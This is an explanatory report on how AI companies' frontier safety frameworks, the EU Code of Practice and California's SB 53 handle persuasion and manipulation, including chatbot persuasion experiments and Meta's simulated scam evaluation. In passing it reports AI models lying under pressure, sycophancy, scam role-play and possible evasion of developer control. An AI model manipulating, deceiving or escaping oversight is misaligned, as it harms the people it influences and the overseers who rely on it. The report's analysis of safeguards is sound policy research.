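# How AI companies' frontier safety frameworks handle persuasion and manipulation

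## What does it mean for a frontier framework to cover persuasion?

A frontier framework is a document in which an AI company states which severe risks it tests its most capable models for and how it will respond if a model proves dangerous. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. The titles vary (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Microsoft a Frontier Governance Framework), but the documents serve roughly the same purpose. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. Companies disagree about whether frameworks should also cover AI that persuades or manipulates people, and a few have changed their minds.

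### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their frameworks early. Most of the other frameworks followed voluntary commitments that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to them. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung, Naver, Zhipu, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed in February 2025, just before the next summit, in Paris (MLex, 2025).

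The signatories promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. In it, each company has to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. It also has to describe its safeguards and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back down, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model.

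The commitments do not list severe risks. They mention societal risks once, as a subject on which signatories will prioritise research. So a company that left persuasion out of its framework did not violate the commitments.

By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by the AI evaluation group METR, lists nothing for six companies: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

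### How a framework works

Biological weapons make the clearest example, because most companies cover them and have had the longest to think about them.

A company first chooses a risk domain, which is a class of severe harm. It then describes one or more threat models, each a way that an AI model could lead to that harm. In the biological domain, the usual threat model is that someone with a little scientific training wants to make a known pathogen, lacks the expertise, and gets it from the model.

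A company uses the threat model to identify which ability to worry about, then writes that ability down as a capability threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Amazon's threshold if it would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Both companies are measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with tools already available.

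The company then evaluates the model. It may ask the model questions written by biology experts and compare its answers with the experts' own. It may also run an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model and others without it. Finally, the company responds to the results. OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached "High" until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at the next level up, "Critical", it requires safeguards during development.

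Some companies also use thresholds that measure what a model does rather than what it can do. For example, xAI's August 2025 framework allows deployment if the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

Covering biological weapons in a framework is manageable because few people can turn a pathogen into a weapon, so a model's help to a novice is easy to distinguish from what the novice could already do, and because nobody disputes that the result is a harm. Persuasion is harder to cover. Advertisers, campaigners and fraudsters are already good at it, so it isn't obvious what baseline to compare a model with, and a great deal of persuasion is harmless or welcome.

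### Persuasion and harmful manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by "exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information" in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. Deception is the kind of manipulation that creates a false belief, but people can also be manipulated without being deceived, for instance when someone plays on their emotions.

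The authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body.

They also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome, since either can occur without the other. A person given honest, good reasons to believe a meal is nutritious might feed it to a child who turns out to be allergic to it. Many philosophical accounts hold that manipulation wrongs the person even when things turn out well. Most of the frameworks from 2025 and 2026 that address the subject use the label "harmful manipulation", which combines the two by referring to influence that works by deception or by exploiting weaknesses and that also leaves people worse off.

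The distinction between persuasion and manipulation affects what a company tests and blocks. An experiment that counts how many people a model wins over measures persuasion, so a model that argues honestly and one that lies effectively could get the same score. Training a model to refuse all persuasion would mean giving up legitimate uses such as fitness coaching in order to block fraud.

People use the terms "persuasion" and "manipulation" loosely. METR calls the risk "advanced persuasion" but describes it as malicious actors carrying out large-scale manipulation, such as election interference. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses the label "harmful manipulation" and includes persuasion among the means. A company's definition is therefore a safer guide to what its framework covers than its heading.

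### Four questions

A company can mention manipulation and commit itself to nothing. Four questions, which follow the working parts of a framework, show how far it has gone:

1. Does the company name manipulation, or persuasion, as a risk it covers?
2. Does it set a threshold?
3. Does it have a test that could show that a model has reached the threshold?
4. Does anything follow if the model fails the test?

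The answers to these questions can differ for the same risk. Anthropic's framework of May 2025, for example, named cyber operations as a serious risk and promised to test for it, but said that the exact threshold and the safeguards were not yet clear. Without a threshold, the company isn't obliged to act on any particular test result. A company can also set a threshold but have no way of telling whether a model has reached it.

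Answering yes to all four questions would only show what a company has written down, which may differ from what it does. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, where companies usually publish test results, although it had committed in its framework to share such results.

### Twelve frameworks compared

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the twelve frameworks. METR has a stake in the subject because it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The report lists the following risks for each company.

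| Company | Risks covered, according to METR | Manipulation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research and development (R&D); cyber operations | No |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | No |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning R&D; misalignment | Yes |
| Magic | Cyberoffence; AI R&D; autonomous replication and adaptation; biological weapons | No |
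| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | No |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | No |
| G42 | Biological threats; offensive cybersecurity | No |
| Cohere | Malicious use (malware, child sexual exploitation); harmful outputs (illegal discrimination, insecure code) | No |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI R&D | No |
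| Amazon | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI R&D | No |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | No |
| NVIDIA | Cyber offence; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale | Yes |

Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA have manipulation on their lists. METR finds that the most common threat models are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It groups advanced persuasion with autonomous replication and models that secretly pursue their own aims, as capabilities that only some of the companies evaluate.

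Four of the twelve need only a brief description.

- **Magic**, which develops coding models, chose four threat models, gave illustrative capability levels for them, and promised to develop detailed tests before deploying a frontier coding model.
- **Naver**, a South Korean internet company, divided the field into loss of control and misuse in the framework that METR counted, NAVER (2024). Its replacement, NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), sorts risks by whom an AI service might hurt and whether the damage is to life and safety, to economic value or through unjust discrimination. Manipulation still has no entry of its own.
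- **G42**, of Abu Dhabi, has thresholds for biological and cyber threats only, but G42 names "Advanced Manipulation" in its online summary as a potential future addition.
- **Cohere** concentrates on risks to the businesses that use its models, and so leaves out most of what the other companies call catastrophic.

### How the count changed

METR's first edition, from August 2024, covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It gave four threat models (biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research). It left out persuasion because METR was looking for what the three companies had in common, and only OpenAI's framework at the time included persuasion, as one of its four risk categories.

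METR's March 2025 edition was the first to compare all twelve companies and list each one's risks separately. Two of the companies, OpenAI and NVIDIA, covered persuasion. In December the number was again two, but Google DeepMind had replaced OpenAI. OpenAI removed the category in its April 2025 revision, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation on 22 September.

So the total stayed steady because one company left the count and another entered it. The Seoul commitments did little to extend coverage of this risk. Of the nine companies that joined the comparison between August 2024 and March 2025, only NVIDIA listed persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says "several developers" added sections on manipulation, misalignment and autonomous replication during 2025, but METR's two 2025 tables show only one addition for manipulation.

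### How far to trust the table

METR's table is out of date. It uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, but version 3.0 followed in February 2026, and METR's current index lists version 3.4. Microsoft and xAI added manipulation to their frameworks in 2026, after the EU's Code of Practice listed it among the risks that signatories must always consider.

A more lasting problem is that the table records which risks a company names, not how well it handles them. Anthropic's cyber operations, which have no threshold, get the same kind of entry as its CBRN weapons, which have two. The same problem affects the entries for manipulation. Elsewhere in the December edition, METR counts nine companies whose frameworks contain capability thresholds, and NVIDIA is not among them. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, though it marks it as exploratory. On METR's evidence, then, only one of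 the twelve companies had gone beyond naming manipulation as a risk by the end of 2025.

Scores for the frameworks as a whole also give good reason not to treat a long list of risks as a sign of a strong framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve documents against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%. Google DeepMind, the only company to cover all four risk domains the paper suggests, got 20%, and NVIDIA got 16%. Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which listed manipulation, scored highest, at 34% and 33%. These scores are not specific to manipulation, and they too measure what companies have written rather than whether it works.

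A "no" in the table can also mislead. The table omits G42's possible future addition and Anthropic's reason for leaving persuasion out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) records that Anthropic consulted experts about highly persuasive models and concluded that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. Meta's entry reads "cybersecurity", but one of the scenarios under that heading is automated scams, which work by deceiving people.

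When a framework leaves out a risk, outsiders can't tell for most companies whether the company considered the risk and excluded it or never considered it. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' explanations for the risks they excluded, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10%.

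## Why do Meta and Amazon leave persuasion out?

Neither company explains in its framework why it leaves persuasion out. Meta does publish four tests that a risk must pass to be included, so readers can work out which ones persuasion might fail. Amazon names three risk domains without saying how it chose them.

### Meta's framework from 2025 to 2026

Meta's first framework, released on 3 February 2025, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons (Meta, 2025). Meta argued that starting from specific catastrophic outcomes would let it concentrate on the most urgent ones rather than spread its efforts over "a wide range of theoretical risks". If a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios, and Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop developing the model.

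Version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed on 7 April 2026. It lowers the threshold for high risk, so a model only has to "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario to qualify. But it also lets Meta proceed once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate, where the first version had "Stop" and "Do not release".

Meta also added a third domain, loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Below the three full domains, Meta lists emerging risks that it thinks deserve investigation but can't yet test well enough. The list covers nuclear and radiological weapons, AI that operates physical machinery such as drone swarms, and some further ways of losing control, but not manipulation.

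A lack of mature tests is a poor explanation for Meta's omission of persuasion. Researchers have measured chatbot persuasion on tens of thousands of people, whereas Meta's proposed test for physical autonomy is a rough outline that involves landing a simulated drone on a piece of furniture.

Meta was still using version 2 in July 2026, when it published its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model card for Meta's October model, Muse Wonder, assesses the same three domains.

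### The four tests

Meta's tests closely resemble those in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members in June 2025 included Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Meta's test | What it requires | The Forum's counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | A causal path leads to the outcome, and Meta can simulate at least one scenario along it | A credible path to extreme harm, even an unlikely one |
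| Catastrophic | The harm is large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible | Severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars |
| Net new | Nobody could currently bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost without general-purpose AI | The model adds risk beyond what existing tools already allow |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the impact immediately, or no feasible remedy exists | The impact could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible |

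The Frontier Model Forum uses its four features to describe the risks for which frontier frameworks are "especially valuable". Meta is stricter and requires a risk to pass all four tests. The Forum also lists the domains on which its members were converging: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Persuasion is not on the list, but Google added its manipulation threshold three months later. A company can therefore accept criteria like these and still include the risk.

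Meta concedes that some catastrophic harms won't meet its framework's criteria because they may "unfold gradually or be partially remediable". It calls these harms serious and leaves them to "other safety and integrity processes" outside the framework. Meta doesn't name these harms. Persuasion seems an obvious candidate, but this is an inference.

### A chatbot campaign to swing an election

Suppose a foreign government uses an AI model to run thousands of online personas in the last two months of a close national election. Each persona holds long private conversations with undecided voters and lies when it helps. The government's preferred candidate wins narrowly. Would Meta's framework cover this outcome?

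Persuasion probably meets Meta's requirement that a threat scenario be **plausible**. The causal path is easy to describe, and researchers can simulate its central step by having people talk to a chatbot and measuring whether they change their minds. The rest is harder to simulate, including whether voters would talk to the personas and what the other side would do. This difficulty matters more now because Meta tries to simulate the whole path to catastrophe in version 2 of its framework, whereas in the first version it needed a scenario to capture only "an essential part" of that path.

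Whether a stolen election counts as **catastrophic** depends on what the winner does with power and on whose definition applies. Meta requires devastating effects, and a stolen election followed by a fairly ordinary government might not qualify. The Forum cites the US emergency agency FEMA, whose definition of a catastrophic incident includes extraordinary disruption that severely affects "government functions". A government that owes its position to a foreign power's deception could plausibly meet that definition.

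Meta's framework requires a harm to be **net new**. Campaigns, governments and troll farms already try to swing elections, sometimes successfully. But Meta's wording allows an old harm to count as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale, for a new kind of actor or at a much lower cost. The experiments in the next part give some evidence on whether AI does this for persuasion.

Meta also changed the comparison in 2026. In the first version, Meta asked whether the outcome was achievable with "existing tools and resources", which the Forum understood to include other companies' frontier models. On that reading, once one persuasive chatbot was on the market, the next would add little. The Forum calls this danger "risk creep", where many models each add a little risk and the total keeps growing, though no single model crosses a line. Version 2 compares the outcome with a world without general-purpose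 AI, so the election case passes the test more easily.

**Instantaneous or irremediable.** The case for including persuasion is weakest here, because persuasion takes weeks and a country can sometimes undo the result. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok, and the country voted again the following May. The counterargument is that power changes hands on a fixed date even if minds change gradually, and a new government can appoint judges or start a war before anyone proves what happened. Romania's court also acted before anyone had won the presidency.

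On a strict reading, the election case fails the fourth test, which is enough to exclude it. It could pass or fail the second and third.

### Is AI persuasion "net new"?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. The researchers recruited 76,977 people in Britain and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and those in the treatment groups then talked with a model that tried to change their minds. The researchers compared the treatment groups' later ratings with those of a control group.

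Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions about 41% further than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%. The set-up the researchers optimised most heavily for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. More than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

The models were persuasive mostly because they packed a lot of information into the conversation. Additional training for persuasion increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions about how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so an operator who optimises only for persuasion may unintentionally produce a deceptive model.

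Opinions on political issues are easier to shift than votes for a well-known candidate. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements tested in the two previous presidential elections. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved around ten points.

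None of this shows that a chatbot campaign would change an election result. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, and most voters do not have political arguments with a stranger's chatbot. A shift of a few points on an attitude scale is also not the same as a shift of a few percent of votes. A rival campaign could run chatbots too, and their effects might largely cancel out.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the difficulty of reaching voters. Across two survey experiments with 10,417 people, they found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had been exposed to them. They then simulated campaign costs and estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with chatbots, compared with $100 with traditional methods.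 But they judged traditional methods much easier to scale up for now.

That is the most relevant evidence for Meta's third test, because it addresses cost and scale. A saving of a quarter to a half is meaningful, but hardly enough to bring an unattainable outcome within reach. On the 2025 evidence, Meta could reasonably say that the election case was not yet net new. But the estimate is sensitive to how easily a campaign can get people to talk to a chatbot, which is getting easier as people spend more time with AI assistants.

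### The exception for scams

Meta's framework does cover one kind of deception. Its third cybersecurity outcome is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams". The examples include pig butchering, in which a fraudster builds a relationship with someone over weeks or months and then talks them into a fake investment. Meta lists grooming victims among the steps that AI could automate.

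Meta tested this ability before releasing its Muse Spark model in April 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes 852 scenarios, built by a company called Charlemagne Labs, that range from romance scams to targeted phishing. In each, the tested model tries to talk a simulated victim into an action such as clicking a link or installing software. The victim is another AI model with secret instructions to be sceptical. A third model scores the attacker on how believable it is, how consistent its story is and how many turns it stays plausible.

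Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100. Kimi K2.5, the best of the four open models Meta compared it with, scored 54.0, though a length limit cut off half of its replies and may have lowered its score. Without system-level safeguards, Muse Spark complied with 68.8% of the requests to act as a scammer. With the safeguards in Meta's assistant, it complied with between 0.1% and 0.4%.

Meta concluded that the score did not make the model high risk. Charlemagne Labs had analysed the economics of scams and found that AI could help criminals most at stages other than the conversation with the victim, such as hacking and reconnaissance. This is a sensible argument about fraud, but it has little bearing on politics, where most of the operation is conversation.

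The test is also a limited measure of persuasion, because no humans take part and the score reflects whether the lies hold up, not whether the victim gives in. Still, it tests persuasion to some extent, and it belongs to a risk domain with a threshold and consequences. Meta kept social engineering under cybersecurity in its July report. Elsewhere in the April report, Meta tested whether Muse Spark itself deceives people, partly under loss of control, because a systematically deceptive model could undermine oversight. Meta also tested for sycophancy, which it places outside the framework's catastrophic risk domains.

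Scams do not obviously pass Meta's own tests. Pig butchering is gradual by design, and banks and police sometimes recover the money. Large-scale fraud is also old, but Meta treats it as net new because AI could make it significantly cheaper or faster. A political version of the scenario would need few changes. It would use the same fake accounts and build trust just as slowly, but the aim would be to win a vote rather than get a bank transfer.

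Meta is also flexible about loss of control. It requires only the failure of a mechanism for keeping AI under control, not a catastrophe, because it assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. In one of the emerging scenarios, people lose the ability to oversee AI as they come to depend on it, and Meta says this erosion "can be gradual". So the fourth test explains the omission of manipulation less well than it first seems to.

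### Amazon's three domains

Amazon's framework covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research, each with one capability threshold. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it would let a moderately skilled person (for instance, someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking) find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. It reaches the research threshold if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks.

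Amazon says its thresholds describe abilities that could cause "severe public safety risks". It never defines the phrase, but the domains it chose suggest that it mostly means physical safety. Even automated research qualifies because it might speed up work on weapons and cyberattacks. On that reading, a manipulated election would not qualify, because it would harm people's rights and institutions more than their safety.

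Amazon doesn't say why it leaves persuasion out, so any explanation is a guess. Its framework does not mention persuasion or manipulation, and has no equivalent of Meta's statement about gradual harms. Amazon says the framework complements a broader responsible AI programme with eight dimensions. But in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a set of answers to an OECD questionnaire, Amazon writes that it uses the frontier framework to define and classify the risks of its Nova models.

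Amazon's evaluations follow the same list. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) assessed what was then the company's most capable model in the three domains. Amazon later evaluated a smaller model, Nova 2.0 Lite, in the same three. The framework's tests do not measure how persuasive these models are.

Amazon promises to revisit the framework at least once a year, but the original version still appears to be the current one. A new model may be the next test of that promise. Amazon is cutting back several Nova models, including Premier, to concentrate on a new frontier effort, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). Unlike Meta, Amazon has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it may be assessing manipulation in documents it doesn't publish.

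### Critics and the best reply

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk: Decisive and Accumulative*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that smaller harms from AI, including manipulation, could accumulate and weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Most discussion of AI catastrophe instead assumes a single decisive event. If Kasirzadeh is right, Meta's fourth test excludes some routes to catastrophe by definition, because it requires a catastrophe to be sudden or impossible to remedy.

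The best argument for leaving persuasion out is that frontier frameworks serve a narrow purpose. Holding back a model makes sense when a single misuse could kill thousands of people before anyone can respond. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sudden harms tend to arrive without enough warning for a company to react. An influence campaign lasts for weeks and leaves traces, so a company can look for it and close the accounts. The Forum adds that countries broadly agree on the extreme risks in frameworks, while views of other AI risks may vary by culture. A company that withheld a model for being too politically persuasive would have to decide which persuasion is legitimate.

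The experiments partly support this reply. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's persuasiveness depended less on its size than on how its developers trained and instructed it, and that a small open model with extra training could be about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. Amazon says its framework is for risks unique to frontier models as they grow. If people can build a persuasive chatbot without a frontier model, holding back frontier models won't prevent much harmful persuasion.

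This is a good argument against making persuasion a reason to halt a release, but a much weaker one against testing for it. Meta could add manipulation to its list of emerging risks without committing to halt anything, as it did with drone swarms. Its other processes can only catch what Meta can see. Since July 2026, outside developers have been able to build on Muse Spark 1.1, so a campaign can use Meta's model without taking place on Facebook or Instagram, where Meta can watch how the accounts behave.

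## Why did Microsoft and xAI add manipulation in 2026?

Neither Microsoft's nor xAI's 2025 frameworks covered manipulation. Microsoft added it in February 2026 and xAI at the end of June. The most likely reason for both additions is the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. Both companies had signed the relevant chapter, but the Code requires much more than either has published.

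### What the Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risk. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply. Its third chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers those duties.

To identify systemic risks, a company that follows the chapter works through a broad list of possible harms, from major accidents to damage to democratic processes, and decides which of them its model could cause. Whatever it decides, it must also include four "specified" risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. So a signatory can't use its own criteria to exclude manipulation, as Meta could with its four tests.

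The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". "Strategic" presumably rules out a chatbot that misinforms people by accident, and "distortion" seems meant to exclude honest argument, though the Code's glossary defines neither word. The targets have to be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so tricking one person could count only if that person held a position like finance minister. The Code lists the means as persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. It doesn't qualify "persuasion", so only the word "distortion" separates an unfair campaign from a fair one.

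The definition also singles out long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. The harms it lists are damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, including exploitation based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion.

A foreign government's chatbot campaign to swing an election would fit every part of this. It would still fit if the campaign took weeks or a court might annul the result, because the Code treats speed and irreversibility as contributing features of a systemic risk, whereas Meta requires one or the other. The Code does require a risk to be specific to the most capable models, and manipulation arguably meets that requirement least well of the four risks, since small models can be persuasive too.

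For each specified risk, Measure 4.1 requires the company to define measurable tiers, which are the Code's version of capability thresholds. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A company may use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them, but not for the four specified ones. The company also has to describe the safeguards for each tier, estimate when its models will reach the next one, and run state-of-the-art evaluations. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict, withhold or recall the model. A signatory that did all this for manipulation would answer yes to all four questions set out earlier.

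The public might never see those answers. Signatories must give an unredacted framework to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the rules, within five business days of approving it. They only have to publish a summary, without sensitive commercial details, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories to the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as it announced on 31 July 2025 (Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)). Meta declined to sign and is not on the list (Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025)).

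Declining to sign doesn't exempt a company from the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company has to demonstrate compliance by other means and can expect closer scrutiny and larger fines than signatories.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

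### California's narrower definition

Several of these companies must also comply with California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds for "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

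The incident also has to involve the model doing one of a few listed things:

- giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

California's law does not list manipulation. It does list theft, which includes theft by false pretence, so a model that ran a billion-dollar fraud on its own could qualify. A stolen election would not qualify, because the law measures harm by injuries and property losses, and because people would be directing the campaign. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so the Code can cover a stolen election even if nobody is hurt. A company that wrote its framework only for California would have no legal reason to mention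 manipulation.

### Microsoft's placeholder

The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) tracked three capabilities: help with CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft left "more culturally contextual risks" to its wider governance programme, because they depend heavily on how and where people use a model. Persuasion fits that description, although Microsoft did not mention it there.

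The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft defines the latter as a model's ability "to strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale", which is nearly the Code's wording. The definition leaves out the Code's mention of high-stakes decision-makers, so it's unclear whether it covers a model that could deceive a handful of central bankers.

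For each of the three original capabilities, Microsoft's appendix has a table of four risk levels. A model rated "high" or "critical" needs further review and safeguards before release. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough. Manipulation has no such table, and Microsoft writes only that it is "researching approaches to evaluating models for manipulation risk" and to setting criteria for what risk to accept. The entry on loss of control has the same wording. The promise to pause formally applies to manipulation, but Microsoft hasn't said what result would trigger it.

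Microsoft might not closely examine an unusually persuasive model. It first screens models with benchmarks for six general abilities, including mathematical reasoning, spatial understanding and software engineering, and looks more closely only at those with frontier capabilities. None of these benchmarks measures persuasion, and with the right training, a model could be very persuasive without standing out at mathematics. Microsoft intends to screen for each tracked capability directly as tests improve.

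Microsoft's one specific measure already in place is a ban on customers using its generative AI services to intentionally misinform users or manipulate their behaviour. Microsoft adds that persuasion risks often stem from particular deployments and contexts, which is similar to the reason it gave in 2025 for handling contextual risks elsewhere.

Microsoft doesn't seem to regard the addition as a major change. The overview of the past year in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes the framework update as addressing loss of control, without mentioning manipulation. The framework's change log describes the revision as a one-year update after the completion of the EU's Code, New York's RAISE Act and California's law, and lists the two new capabilities first among the changes.

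### xAI's four versions

xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, took longer to get there. In its draft of February 2025, xAI divided the field into malicious use and loss of control, and most of its thresholds were placeholders such as "X%". The word "manipulation" appears only in connection with people trying to manipulate Grok, xAI's model.

On 20 August, xAI (2025) published a version that kept the two categories and set two firm limits, one on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions and one on dishonesty. On 30 December, xAI (2025) revised the framework to comply with SB 53 and adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The revision still did not include manipulation, five months after xAI said it would sign the Code's safety chapter.

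xAI's dishonesty limit required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that measures lying under pressure rather than manipulation. MASK first puts a model in a scenario where it has a reason to lie. Separate questions then establish what the model believes without that pressure. If the model has a consistent belief and its answer under pressure contradicts it, the answer counts as a lie.

MASK measures how readily a model lies, not whether its lies convince anyone. A model whose lies fooled nobody would still score badly, and a model that misled people with carefully selected facts could get a perfect score. The usual worry is that a person will tell a model to manipulate people, and the danger then depends on how good the model is at manipulation.

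xAI's sycophancy tests measure influence in the opposite direction, from the user to the model. In one, the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, and the score is how often the model changes its own answer. In another, xAI adds opposite beliefs to the same conversation, such as that aliens are or aren't real, and compares the replies. A sycophantic model can entrench a false belief that someone already holds, which is a real harm, but these tests don't show whether it could give them a new one.

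The dishonesty limit did not constrain xAI much either. The week after publishing the August framework, xAI announced the release of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong. xAI explained that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant.

The version of 30 June 2026 is much closer to the Code. xAI (2026) names the same four primary risk domains as the Code and cites the safety chapter in footnotes as the source of its terminology and the basis of its analysis. But it takes its definition of harmful manipulation from Google DeepMind, describing the risk as "models with high manipulative capabilities potentially being misused" in ways that could cause large-scale harm. Its definition of CBRN risk also repeats, almost word for word, one that METR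 quotes from Google DeepMind's framework. The manipulation definition doesn't explain what manipulation is, and because it refers to misuse, it doesn't clearly cover a model that manipulates people without being told to.

xAI gives CBRN weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks a subsection each, with a description of the danger and of xAI's approach to it. Manipulation has none. xAI also dropped both numerical limits from the earlier versions. It now promises to evaluate every identified risk and to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, in language that closely follows the Code's, and it mentions "risk tiers" without publishing any. So the new framework covers more risks than the old one, but readers can no longer check a model's results against a number.

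### The codeword test

xAI had in fact tested for manipulation before it named the risk in its framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, has a section on harmful manipulation, which describes the threat as large-scale disinformation and damage to how a society forms its beliefs.

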